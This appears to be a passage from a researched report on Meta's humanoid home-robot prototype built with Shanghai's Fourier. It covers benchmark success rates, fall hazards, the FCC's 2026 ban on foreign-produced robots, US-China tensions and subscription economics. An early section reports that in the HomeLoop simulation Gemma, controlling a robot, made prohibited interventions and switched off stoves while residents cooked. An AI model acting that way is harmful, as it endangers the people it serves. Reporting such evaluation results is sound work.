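| Packing identical lunches | 6% |

Scrubbing a board repeats one movement, while packing identical lunches requires choosing and placing several items without mixing them up. Longer chores give the model more chances to fail, but it also struggled with some short tasks, turning off the stove in only 46% of attempts.

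Another model did much worse in a more independent test, which RoboCasa's maintainers ran themselves. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 354 of 1,500 attempts, or 23.6%. The model moved objects from the sink to the counter 97% of the time but failed all 30 attempts to get toasted bread, so excelling at one movement doesn't guarantee success at other kitchen tasks. This doesn't mean that ZimaBlue's results are inflated, because the two models are different.

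Testing in a single home can also be misleading. *HomeLoop* (2026), a November simulation of robots working with smart-home devices, used Google's Gemma model to control a robot. Gemma passed 11 tasks in the main house but failed nine of them in at least one of ten other homes. A simple scripted program had completed all of those tasks in the same homes, so they were possible.

Gemma sometimes took harmful actions as well as leaving work unfinished. It made no prohibited interventions in the main run but made some in 15 episodes in the other homes. In seven of the eight homes where *HomeLoop* tested it, Gemma turned off the stove while a resident was cooking.

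### Robots on sale, with people behind them

1X's NEO, the home humanoid with the same Nvidia computer as Max, comes closest to a test with paying customers. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO would not be fully autonomous at first and that human operators would control it. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described a robot that was already on sale but was controlled by an operator wearing a virtual reality headset.

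NEO's hands have tendons, touch sensors and force control, and they resist water, so hardware is not the obvious problem. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, argues that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. It is unclear how much of NEO's work remote operators do. That share matters more than any list of chores, because a robot that needs an operator all day, rather than once a week, is closer to a remote cleaning service than a household appliance.

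Robot makers' videos are little help in judging this, because they often don't disclose whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten popular videos from robot makers in late October. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous. One had partial labels, five had none, and the site couldn't check the last. None told viewers when a person was steering. Token Runner is a small site and its sample is small, but anyone can repeat the count.

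A single success rate doesn't give buyers all the information they want. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed people without robotics training real test data, descriptions of failures and videos. The participants wanted results from past tests and the robot's own estimate of how well it would do at a new task. Such an estimate would be useful in a home robot, because its owner will soon ask for something that nobody has tested.

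### What if the robot falls on someone?

A robot that folds every towel perfectly could still be too dangerous for a family home. If Max, at its reported 48 kilograms, falls and its center of mass drops 0.65 meters, it releases

*E* = *mgh* = 48 × 9.8 × 0.65 ≈ 306 joules.

If Max fell stiffly, like a pole pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 6 meters per second, or 22 kilometers per hour. The fall would have the same energy as a 10-kilogram sack of rice dropped from about 3 meters.

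Much of this energy would go into the floor and the robot rather than a child nearby. But if a tenth of it, about 31 joules, went into a child's head over a distance of 1 centimeter, the average force would be about 3,000 newtons, enough to risk fracturing the skull. Padding that spread the impact over 5 centimeters would cut the force to about 600 newtons. Crouching would also help, because if the robot lowered its center of mass by 0.4 meters before it toppled, the rest of the fall would release about 118 joules.

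Legs also make it risky to cut the power, which is the usual safety measure for machines. A wheeled robot like Memo stays upright when its motors stop, but a walking robot collapses and may fall on the person who pressed the button. It needs to sit or kneel first, which takes time and working motors.

Safety standards do not yet fully cover humanoid robots in the home. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 13482, its standard for personal care robots, in 2014, well before companies began selling walking humanoids to families. It covers mobile robots that do jobs around the home and deals with hazards such as collisions and instability. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that have to balance actively, but that standard is for industrial robots, whose users are trained adults.

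A safety standard for home robots would have to assume that a child might pull on the robot's arm or sleep on the floor behind it. Without such a standard, Meta or any other seller would have to decide how often a robot may fall, how hard it may land and what it should do when someone is underneath. Keeping the robot away from small children would reduce the risk, but it would also make the robot less useful to their families, who are among those with the most toys to pick up.

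## Can a humanoid built in Shanghai be imported or sold in the United States?

Meta can probably bring a few Shanghai-built prototypes into the United States for research. But no company can sell a new Shanghai-built humanoid in the country unless the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, grants an exemption. This restriction comes from a July 2026 decision by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications equipment. The decision applies to robots from every foreign country, and moving only the final assembly to the United States may not be enough to avoid it.

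### How a radio regulator came to block robots

Almost all electronics give off some radio energy, which can disturb other devices. Most therefore need FCC approval, called equipment authorization, before anyone imports, markets or sells them in the United States. The FCC now also uses this approval to keep out products that the government considers a security risk. For robots, it happened like this:

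1. On July 27, 2026, a group of government agencies convened by the White House determined that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" pose an unacceptable risk to national security.
2. A 2019 law requires the FCC to act on such determinations. The next day, in Public Notice DA 26-786, the FCC (2026) added these robots to its Covered List of risky equipment.
3. Equipment on the Covered List can't get a new authorization, and every applicant has to certify that its product isn't on the list.
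4. Without an authorization, a company generally can't import, market or sell a new model.

The Covered List used to name particular companies, such as Huawei. The FCC has since added categories of foreign products, starting with drones in December 2025 and home routers in March 2026. The FCC describes the robots as "identified by place of production, not by entity", so whether a robot is covered doesn't depend on who owns its manufacturer.

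People can keep the robots they have, and shops can go on selling models that the FCC has already authorized, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). But a robot doesn't qualify just because a company designed or built it before July 28, the law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Max was probably still unfinished on that date, so it is very unlikely to have been authorized.

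Meta couldn't easily rely on an older Fourier model either. Fourier showed the GR-3 in Las Vegas in January, but it is unclear whether that robot has FCC authorization. Even if it does, the FCC's general waiver for older models, which lasts until at least January 1, 2029, covers only software and firmware updates. A new head, new hands or different proportions would need a separate waiver.

The FCC granted the first such waiver for a robot in October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). It was probably the one-year waiver for Intel described in Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). The FCC granted Intel's waiver to avoid disrupting chip manufacturing for Intel's customers. Meta would struggle to make a similar case for a robot that tidies up toys.

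### Why the government objects to foreign robots

The determination gives three main reasons. Foreign governments or criminals could use a robot's data to spy on Americans, they could take control of the robot remotely, and a foreign supplier could cut off deliveries. *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here’s why* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes the FCC's concern that robots have "high-fidelity sensors" whose data is vulnerable to theft.

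The first two concerns are serious for a robot like Max, which would carry cameras through bedrooms and could hurt someone if a hacker controlled its arms. But the factory's location is a poor guide to who can see the camera images. A robot built in Shanghai could run Meta's software and send its data only to Meta, while one built in Texas could have badly secured software. Location still matters somewhat, because a manufacturer could hide a backdoor in the robot's low-level software that its customer would struggle to find. Of the three concerns, the rule best fits the one about supply.

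It also fits the FCC's goal of moving manufacturing back to the United States. FCC chair Brendan Carr said in August that "now is the time to onshore a lot of the investment," according to *FCC chair says robot import restrictions aim to boost US production* (2026).

### Does Max fit the definition?

A robot has to meet every condition in the definition to count as an advanced robotic device. Max appears to meet them all:

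| Condition | Max, as reported |
|---|---|
| Moves on the ground | Has two legs |
| Works at a distance from a human operator, using commands or sensor data | Recognizes voices and gestures from several meters away |
| Weighs over 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station | Weighs about 106 pounds |
| Has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings | Has cameras |
| Can connect to a network at 200 kilobits per second or more | Not reported, but very likely |
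| Uses software, on board or elsewhere, for jobs such as movement, perception or remote control | Runs AI models on its Jetson Thor computer |

It would be hard to design a useful home robot that falls outside this definition. Running the AI in an American data center wouldn't help, because the definition includes remote software. A robot with a network connection just under 200 kilobits per second would fall outside it, but a 10-gigabyte update to its AI model would take more than four and a half days (80 billion bits / 200,000 bits per second = 400,000 seconds), and the robot couldn't send good video to Muse.

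Replacing the legs with wheels wouldn't help either. In *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects the rule to cover mobile warehouse robots but not robot arms bolted to a factory floor. The FCC seems to read the definition broadly. On August 20 it confirmed that vehicles following fixed paths around a warehouse may also count, according to the law firm Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

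Much of Fourier's older business probably falls outside the definition, which excludes medical devices, including equipment that helps people walk. Fourier should therefore still be able to seek authorization for new rehabilitation exoskeletons. A humanoid companion for a nursing home wouldn't qualify for the exclusion just because its users are patients.

### What counts as "foreign-produced"?

The FCC borrowed its definition from the rules that favor American goods in government purchasing. A robot is foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product" under those rules, which normally requires two things:

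- The company manufactures the robot in the United States.
- Components made in the United States account for more than 65% of the total cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

A robot built in Shanghai would therefore be foreign even if Meta owned the factory, while a Fourier factory in Ohio could make a domestic one. Components of unknown origin generally count as foreign, so a company that wants its robot to count as domestic also has to track where its parts come from.

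### A few prototypes for research

Meta can probably import Max for its own engineers to work on. The FCC's FAQ allows companies to import "small batches of unauthorized devices" for product development and testing, as long as nobody markets or sells them, according to Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots*. Allen, Egan and colleagues at the law firm Skadden also apply this guidance to prototypes that the ban would otherwise cover, in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*.

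The import rule, section 2.1204 of the FCC's regulations, currently allows up to 4,000 units. But the FCC has proposed cutting this to 40 for equipment on the Covered List, as Wiley reported in July in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). It is unclear whether the FCC has adopted the proposal. Forty robots would be enough for a laboratory, or for a test like Figure's in 30 rented homes, but not for collecting data from thousands of families.

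Even if Meta imports the robot legally, it may not be allowed to switch it on. According to Wiley, a separate rule, section 2.805, generally prohibits operating radio equipment without an authorization and has only limited exceptions. Meta would have to make sure each test fits one of them, especially outside its own buildings. It also couldn't rent the prototypes to families, because the FCC counts leasing as marketing.

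Meta describes the project as mainly internal research and says it has no current plans to sell the prototypes, which fits these conditions closely. That description may be accurate, but it would also help Meta legally if it had brought a Max into the United States. If Meta held its late August summit in the United States, the robot shown there would have needed this exception, because the ban was already a month old.

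### A consumer robot assembled in Shanghai

A new home robot assembled in Shanghai would need a Conditional Approval, the exemption that lets a product on the Covered List seek equipment authorization. For robots, only the Department of War can grant one. The producer has until January 1, 2028 to apply, and has to provide three kinds of information, which Morgan Lewis lists in detail:

- **Ownership.** The producer has to name its directors, its executives and everyone who owns at least 5% of it. It also has to disclose any foreign government ownership, influence or financing.
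- **Parts and software.** The application needs a full parts list with the origin of each component, the origin of the design and software, and the name of whoever is responsible for updates. The producer also has to identify parts with only one supplier and explain what it would do if that supplier disappeared.
- **A plan for American production.** The plan needs dates, investment amounts and hiring targets covering one to five years. Someone has to report progress to the department every quarter.

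Some of the answers would be awkward for Fourier, which would have to disclose the investment that Shanghai state funds reportedly made in it in January 2025. The department also asks why the producer doesn't make the robot in the United States and whether there are alternatives to the foreign sources. Meta has said that some parts are hard to get there, which partly answers these questions, but it would have to name the parts.

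The plan for American production matters most. A Conditional Approval is meant to give a company time to move its manufacturing to the United States, so even if the application succeeded, production in Shanghai would be temporary. The first Conditional Approvals for drones, granted in March 2026, lasted only until the end of the year, according to Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026).

An application for an exemption has no fixed review time and may be refused. Allen and colleagues expect the department to weigh the applicant's nationality, ownership and supply chain resilience. Ownership could therefore well determine who gets an exemption, even though it doesn't determine whether the ban applies. *FCC chair says robot import restrictions aim to boost US production* reports that, under the earlier bans, waivers went to suppliers outside China while the FCC effectively shut out Chinese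 manufacturers, which is not encouraging for Fourier. Meta might do better as the applicant if it controlled the design and software, but it would still have to explain Fourier's role.

The government has started to grant exemptions in large numbers. On November 20, the FCC announced exemptions for 71 companies that make drones, routers, robots or power inverters, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). In return, the companies promised to invest $4.4 billion and create 4,700 jobs as they moved production. It is unclear how many of the 71 make robots, or whether any makes a humanoid.

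The companies promised an average of about $62 million and 66 jobs each. Meta planned to spend at least $125 billion on capital projects in 2026, so it could easily afford a factory of that size. It would have more difficulty persuading the Department of War to accept a robot designed and built with a Chinese company.

A court could in principle overturn the ban. Opponents of the drone ban had begun to challenge it by March 2026, three months after it started, but no lawsuit against the robot listing seems to have become public.

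### A robot assembled in the United States from Chinese parts

Assembling Chinese parts in an American factory would meet only one of the two requirements. A robot made entirely of Chinese components would have a domestic share of zero, no matter how many Americans worked on it, so it would still be "foreign-produced."

Morgan Stanley's estimates for Tesla's Optimus, about $46,000 for parts with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, give a rough idea of what passing would cost. Suppose every part costs 2.85 times as much from an American supplier. A company could replace $18,500 worth of the Chinese parts with American ones costing about $52,700, and keep the other $27,500 worth. The domestic share would be

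52,700 / (52,700 + 27,500) = 65.7%,

just above the threshold. The company would have replaced only about 40% of the original parts by value, but the bill would rise from $46,000 to about $80,000. To pass the 75% test in 2029, it would pay about $90,000.

Expensive American parts count for more than cheap ones in this test, so a robot that had barely passed could fail if American motors became cheaper, even if its design stayed the same.

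The cost for a robot like Max could be higher or lower than Morgan Stanley's comparison suggests. The bank compared Chinese suppliers with all others, but a Japanese reducer or a Swiss screw also counts as foreign, and some parts may have no American maker. The computer may not be domestic either, since Nvidia is American but relies heavily on factories in Asia. But the purchasing rules apply to the components that go directly into the finished product, so an actuator that an American factory builds around a Chinese magnet may count as American. This would favor a company like 1X, which makes its own motors and transmissions.

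Meta may also be able to avoid the 65% test. The purchasing rules generally waive it for "commercially available off-the-shelf" products, though these must still be manufactured in the United States. Morgan Lewis says that American assembly may not be enough for products outside this exception, which suggests that it might be enough for products inside it. But the term normally means products that companies already sell in substantial quantities to ordinary customers. A new home robot has no sales yet, and Meta can't sell it in the United States until the FCC authorizes it. It is unclear how the FCC would treat such a robot, and its decision could save or cost Meta tens of thousands of dollars per machine.

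A robot that passed these tests could still be refused FCC authorization because of its chips. Since October 13, the FCC has refused to authorize some products containing "logic-bearing" components from companies named on the Covered List, wherever the product comes from. It has already blocked two products over components from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The rule is narrower than a ban on Chinese parts, and the version of the list published in July doesn't name Fourier. For most of Max's motors, screws and magnets, Meta would have to worry about the cost test instead.

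If the robot failed the cost test, it would need a Conditional Approval, just as a robot built in Shanghai would. The company's application would at least be much stronger, because the company could show the department an existing factory.

### A robot sold only abroad

The FCC's rule doesn't apply to a robot shipped from Shanghai to a customer in Singapore or Germany. The robot would have to meet those countries' safety, radio and privacy rules, but it wouldn't need an American authorization, even though Meta is an American company. Meta could also import some of the same robots into the United States for testing under the research exception.

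Meta could use this to launch abroad first and learn from customers before building an American factory. But it would later need two supply chains for one robot, with fewer units in each. It would also be strange for an American company to introduce a major product that its own staff couldn't buy at home.

### How the ban lines up with the project's dates

If work on Max began around late May, the ban came about two months into a three-month build. Li-Chen Miller, the Meta vice president, may have been at Fourier's factory that week. The drone and router bans were already in force when the project started, so Meta's lawyers could have guessed that robots might be banned next.

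Work on Max 2 began in September, when Meta certainly knew about the ban. It also had the FCC's August clarification, which did not loosen the rules for humanoids. Continuing with Fourier makes sense if Max 2 is another research machine, since the research exception would cover it. It is harder to explain if Meta wanted to sell a Shanghai-built robot to Americans soon, because Meta would have been relying on a Conditional Approval. Allen and colleagues reported in August that nobody had yet received one for a robot.

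The project could still lead to a product. Meta could finish the design with Fourier and then have someone else build the robot in the United States. The supplier engineer it sought in Shanghai would be useful, because Meta would need its own contacts with the makers of any Chinese parts it kept. The Shenzhen job posting, which mentions mass production, fits better with making robots or large parts of them in China, either for other countries or in the hope of an exemption.

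Meta doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the ban, and the retellings of The Information's article include no statement from the company about where it would build a robot for American homes. Under the current guidance, Meta has about a year to decide whether to seek a Conditional Approval. To apply, it would have to commit to an American factory for a robot it hasn't said it will sell.

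## How does the partnership fit into the rivalry between the United States and China?

Max could be cited both for and against more cooperation on robots between the United States and China. Meta got a humanoid within months by working with Fourier in Shanghai, which suggests that cooperation works. But Meta told The Information that some parts are hard to get in the United States, and supporters of the import ban worry about that kind of dependence. Hardly anyone in Washington seems to have commented on Max, so the American side of the debate is mostly about Chinese robots in general.

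### Chen Jing's case for cooperation

Chen Jing, the researcher whom Liu and Tao interviewed for the Global Times, made the fullest argument for the partnership. It goes roughly like this:

1. American companies lead in AI. Meta has strong models but is weaker at making hardware.
2. China makes nearly every kind of part a robot needs, so its companies can build robots cheaply and increase production quickly.
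3. Chinese factories want automation, which gives robots plenty of real work and produces data to train them.
4. Each country therefore gains from the other, and separating the two industries, or "decoupling", is "simply unrealistic".

Max fits the first two steps fairly well, although Chen Jing's praise for Fourier's mass production is generous for a company that shipped about 260 humanoids in 2025. The third step matters less for a home robot. A robot that moves boxes in a factory learns little about folding towels, and Figure AI's results suggest that recordings of people are a better source of training data.

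The conclusion is too strong. Morgan Stanley's estimate that Tesla's parts would cost 2.8 times as much without Chinese suppliers suggests separation would be expensive but not impossible. The current division of labor may not last either. Fourier already has a Chinese partner, GigaAI, that supplies AI models, and the Associated Press story carried by ABC News describes Chinese AI as rapidly gaining ground. If Chinese companies can supply both the body and the AI, they will have less need for a partner like Meta.

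### Espionage, sabotage and dependence

American supporters of restrictions mostly share the concerns about spying, sabotage and dependence on foreign factories that led to the import ban. The White House task force whose findings led to the ban also saw a threat to critical infrastructure, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026). The ban doesn't name China, but Constantin argues in *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* (2026) that China is the real target.

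John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has been the ban's most active supporter in Congress. He warned of "backdoors that share sensitive data with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, in the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar on the FCC's Move to Block New Chinese Robots* (2026). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security. There is some evidence for this concern, since the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found an undocumented remote access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog in 2025. The service could have been the result of carelessness rather than spying, and its discovery doesn't show that Fourier's robots have the same problem.

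For Max, the risk of espionage seems manageable. The prototypes are research machines, so their cameras are more likely to record engineers and whiteboards than family bedrooms. Meta could also route all of a robot's network traffic through a computer it controls and block anything unexpected, so that a motor controller, for example, couldn't send video to anyone.

Sabotage is harder to rule out this way, because someone could program a motor controller to misbehave on a certain date or after a certain series of movements, even if the robot has no network connection. Meta would have to inspect the low-level software in dozens of joints, or write its own. That would be a lot of work for a few prototypes but sensible for 100,000 robots in people's homes.

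Max best supports the concern about dependence, because Meta itself brought up the shortage of parts. American lawmakers see a weakness in largely the same relationship that Chen Jing describes as complementary strengths. Chen and the lawmakers disagree about whether the trade would continue in a crisis. China's 2025 licensing rules for magnets, which affected Tesla's robot, are evidence that it might not.

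Robbins (2026), in *Testimony of Michael Robbins*, also supports restrictions, citing China's capture of the drone market as a reason to act early on robots. Robbins runs AUVSI, a trade association for drones and robots, and some of its members would benefit from less competition. But the comparison is reasonable, since China already has about 85% of the humanoid market.

Keeping Chinese robots out of the United States doesn't create American ones. In March, a House subcommittee held a hearing on both the risks of Chinese AI and robots and how to build a secure American technology base (Fenkell, 2026, *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony*). Fenkell, one of the witnesses, is head of policy at Scale AI, an AI data company in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks from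 PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026) includes a call to "invest in trusted American alternatives" and keep federal money away from risky foreign platforms. Meta probably began working with Fourier about two months after the hearing.

### Did anyone in Washington object to Meta?

No member of Congress, US official, think tank or competitor appears to have publicly criticized Meta over Max by early December 2026. InternetUA reports that the partnership caused concern in the United States about data leaks and remote access, without naming anyone who expressed it. The Information tags its article with the FCC's name, so the article probably discusses the import ban, but retellings of it include no reaction from Washington.

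*Embodied AI*, a 2025 Hudson Institute paper by Sobolik, treats humanoids as part of a competition with China that also includes attack drones and self-driving cars. It came out long before the news about Max.

The closest parallel is a letter that Walberg (2026), a Republican congressman from Michigan, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on July 28, the day the FCC announced its ban. The letter was about the American company Omnipresent Robotics and its parent, Hyperscale Data, which had arranged to import humanoid parts and control software from AgiBot, another Shanghai company, and assemble the robots in the United States. They planned to use 143 of the robots at a site in Michigan and eventually sell robots to other companies.

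Walberg objected that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when asked, and that AgiBot had received money from a Shanghai robotics fund. Both objections could apply to Fourier, a Chinese company that reportedly has Shanghai state funds among its investors. But the Michigan project was larger and openly commercial. Meta has reportedly built only a few prototypes and says it has no current plans to sell them.

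That difference may explain the silence. The story also broke just before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were busy. And because the government had already banned the sale of new robots like Max, politicians who object to Chinese robots in American homes have little left to demand from Meta until it announces a product.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered at least three measures against Chinese humanoids in 2026:

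- **The American Security Robotics Act** would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from certain foreign companies. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Chuck Schumer introduced it in the Senate on March 26. According to the Office of Senator Cotton, Schumer argued that the technology threatens Americans' privacy as well as American research and industry. The House version went to a committee on April 2, and ModernAction's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later step.
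- **The GUARD Act** would have national security agencies review humanoids and four-legged robots from China and other "foreign adversaries". Those that pose an unacceptable risk would go on the FCC's Covered List, according to the Select Committee on China's *GUARD Act Endorsements*. Moolenaar introduced it on June 3 with a Republican and a Democratic cosponsor. A House subcommittee approved it on September 1 by voice vote, with no recorded dissent, Legis1 reports.
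- **The annual defense bill**, which the House passed in July, would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to foreign adversaries. Richard Chen, in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, notes that this provision leaves commercial sales alone. The Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026) adds that the bill requires the Pentagon to start deciding whether a nationwide ban is needed.

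None of these bills would stop Meta's research in Shanghai. The defense bill has the best chance of becoming law, because Congress passes one every year. Robotic Learning, a newsletter whose author is skeptical of protectionism, had predicted that lawmakers would add some robot restrictions to a larger bill instead of passing the GUARD Act. The House added some to the defense bill in July, but it is unclear whether the final version will keep them. The other two bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

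The FCC's ban, which came six days after the House vote, goes further than the GUARD Act in one way, because it covers robots from every foreign country. Moolenaar still wants the law, because a future administration could easily reverse the FCC's decision. The current administration could also relax the ban as part of a deal with China.

The ban came about two months before Chinese leader Xi Jinping was due to visit President Trump. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described it to the Associated Press as part of "a steady drumbeat of potential flashpoints". After the two leaders' September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, soon after the news about Max, according to *The AI arms race has a new front*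 (Thorbecke, 2026). It is unclear whether robots came up at either meeting.

### Is Fourier on a US list?

Unitree is on the Pentagon's list of companies that it ties to China's military. The list doesn't stop private American companies from buying Unitree's robots, but since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies. A listing can also discourage other customers and investors.

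Fourier doesn't seem to be on this list. None of the coverage of Max mentions a listing, which journalists would have had good reason to report, though the list itself would be stronger evidence. The Pentagon can also add companies later. A listing would be awkward for Meta, which works with the American military on headsets.

Being on the Commerce Department's Entity List would be a more immediate problem for the project, because Americans generally need a license to send controlled technology to listed companies. There is no report that Fourier is on that list either. Nvidia has publicly worked with Fourier, and Max uses an Nvidia computer, both of which would be less likely if Fourier were listed.

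### What has the import ban changed?

The Associated Press reported in July that Lian Jye Su of Omdia thought the ban could affect joint projects between American and Chinese companies, such as Nvidia's with Unitree. Kangyuxiao Li of Morningstar, also quoted by the AP, expected the ban to protect American developers from price competition, but said it "will not materially slow China's overall humanoid development".

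Meta and Fourier reportedly started Max 2 after the ban, which is weak evidence against Su's prediction. But research projects are the easiest to continue, because companies can still import a few prototypes for testing. The ban could do more damage when Meta has to choose a factory to make a product.

The protection Li described doesn't help all American companies equally. Companies that already build robots in the United States, such as 1X, gain from it, but Meta would lose its cheapest way to make a home robot. If Meta licenses its software to American manufacturers, however, a protected market could bring it more customers.

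Li is probably right about China as a whole. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market for humanoids to reach as much as $15 billion by 2030, and Chinese companies are also targeting Europe. Max is little evidence either way, because the loss of a few prototypes would hardly affect an industry that ships thousands of robots. The loss might matter more to Fourier, which is small and reportedly wants famous customers.

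China accused the United States of protectionism, according to PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The accusation is partly fair, because the FCC's chair has said that companies should move investment to the United States. But a country concerned about dependence on foreign suppliers has reason to want both security and domestic factories.

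### Beijing can block deals too

Chen Jing warned against barriers without mentioning that China had recently stopped one of Meta's deals. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup that offers a popular AI agent, for up to $2.5 billion. China's economic planning agency blocked the purchase, and the companies unwound it, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

Chinese founders started Manus in China, but the company had moved to Singapore and closed its Chinese business. Observers took Meta's purchase as a sign that the startup had escaped Beijing's control, but the Chinese government claimed authority over strategically important technology that Chinese engineers had developed in China.

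Beijing has even more power over Fourier, whose headquarters and factory are still in Shanghai. But the Chinese government has less reason to object, because Meta has not bought Fourier, and the jobs and production remain in China. The Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group, presented the partnership as a good example. That suggests the government is comfortable with Chinese companies building robots for American customers, though a newspaper article isn't official approval.

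China's controls on technology exports could later become a problem for the partnership. The rules ban the export of some technologies, require a license for others, and leave the rest unrestricted. Licensing a patent to a foreign customer or teaching one how to make a part counts as exporting technology, even if no machine is shipped. It is unclear whether any of Fourier's technology needs an export license.

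Because of the American ban, Meta would probably have to move production to the United States to sell a home robot there, and it might need Fourier's designs and manufacturing methods to do so. Meta could therefore need Beijing's permission to comply with American policy.

Both countries also restrict data transfers. China requires companies to pass a government security assessment before they send abroad "important" data or personal information about more than a million people. The threshold is lower for sensitive information such as face scans. Readings from a robot's joints aren't about any person, so a few prototypes in a factory probably raise few problems, but recordings of thousands of Chinese homes could. A 2025 US Justice Department rule restricts Chinese companies' access to bulk sensitive data about Americans, including biometric data on more than 1,000 people. Meta would have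 to be careful about sending videos from American homes to Fourier, even to find out why a robot fell over.

### What could each company learn from the other?

Meta probably learned more about hardware from Fourier than Fourier learned about AI from Meta. Many people in Washington worry about the reverse when American and Chinese companies work together.

Meta could have learned more from Li-Chen Miller's reported stay at Fourier's factory than from the finished robot. An engineer who takes a robot apart can count the teeth on a gear and identify the motors, but it is harder to work out how tightly to assemble a joint, which supplier's parts fail early, or how to adjust the force control so that the robot doesn't shake. People usually learn these things by working with someone who already knows them. Meta still wouldn't have learned how to make the parts that Fourier buys from other companies.

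Fourier could learn what Meta wants in a home robot. Max's proportions, shoes and expressive face, and the projector planned for Max 2, reflect choices about what might work in a home. Fourier promotes its own GR-3 as a home companion, so it could use these ideas without seeing any of Meta's AI.

AI models are easier to copy than manufacturing skill, but also easier to withhold. A robot foundation model with 3 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 6 gigabytes. At 100 megabytes per second, someone with access to the unencrypted file could copy it to a USB drive in about a minute. Meta could encrypt the model, run it in an American data center, or test the robot in Shanghai with simpler software and install the model later.

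If the model ran remotely, Fourier could still record what the robot saw and how it moved, and train another model to imitate the original, which is a form of distillation. But this usually takes a lot of data, and a few prototypes wouldn't produce much in three months. Fourier also doesn't need a partnership to use Meta's older Llama models, because Meta released them for anyone to download.

Nobody has reported whether Meta's models ever ran on a robot in Shanghai, or what terms, if any, cover intellectual property and data. In a contract for a project like this, the companies would normally settle who owns the design of Max's head and hands, whether Fourier can use it in its own robots, and whether Meta can take Fourier's designs for the robot's joints to another manufacturer. Without that last right, Meta might have to develop new joints before an American factory could build the robot.

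## How might Meta earn money from a home robot, and what would the robot learn about its owners?

Meta has announced no price, launch date or business model for a home robot, so any account of how it would make money is speculation. The best-known suggestion is a monthly subscription, but at the prices Meta now charges for Muse, its AI agent, a subscription would cover only a small part of the machine's cost. Under any business model, the robot would have to record much of what happens in private rooms, which is awkward given Meta's privacy record.

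### The robot as a way to sell Muse

The journalist Lance Ulanoff made the case for subscriptions on November 3 in the TechRadar article *Meta's rumored humanoid robot is another AI services Trojan horse*. He argues that companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into increasingly unpopular AI systems and "desperately need consumers to adopt" them. People who wouldn't pay for another chatbot might welcome a robot that tidies up, which would bring the AI service into their home.

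This fits what Meta already does with Muse. It launched the agent in September with a free version and plans at $20 and $100 a month, according to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)推出AI个人智能体Muse* (2026). Zuckerberg had told investors in July that personal agents would be the basis of Meta's next wave of products and revenue. *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026) gives the limits on Muse's work as 500 million tokens a week for $20 and 3 billion for $100. Tokens are the small pieces of text or images that an AI model processes. Since November, Muse has also been able to phone American businesses, but only for paying users. Meta could also charge for household chores, such as clearing the table.

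A robot could use a lot of tokens. If Muse processed one camera image every two seconds for eight hours a day, at 1,000 tokens per image, it would use about 100 million tokens a week, well within the $20 plan. If it had to process ten images a second to guide the hands, it would use about 2 billion a week, and the owner would need the $100 plan. These numbers are guesses, and Max's on-board computer could do the faster image processing without using Meta's data centers.

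The cost of the robot weakens Ulanoff's argument. At $100 a month, Meta would need nearly 17 years to collect the $20,000 that 1X charges for NEO. Muse could bring in extra money after the owner has bought the robot, but not enough to cover its price.

A robot is also an expensive way to get people to try an AI service. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). They only needed an app. It is unclear how many pay. If all 10 million paid $20 a month, Meta would receive $2.4 billion a year, which its advertising business brings in every three and a half days. So a robot makes more sense for raising what existing users pay than for attracting new ones.

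### What would a monthly fee have to cover?

In October 2025, 1X offered NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. The terms were the same in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026), and Компьютерра still gave the $20,000 price in late October. The monthly fee is rent, as TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* points out, so it doesn't go toward owning the robot.

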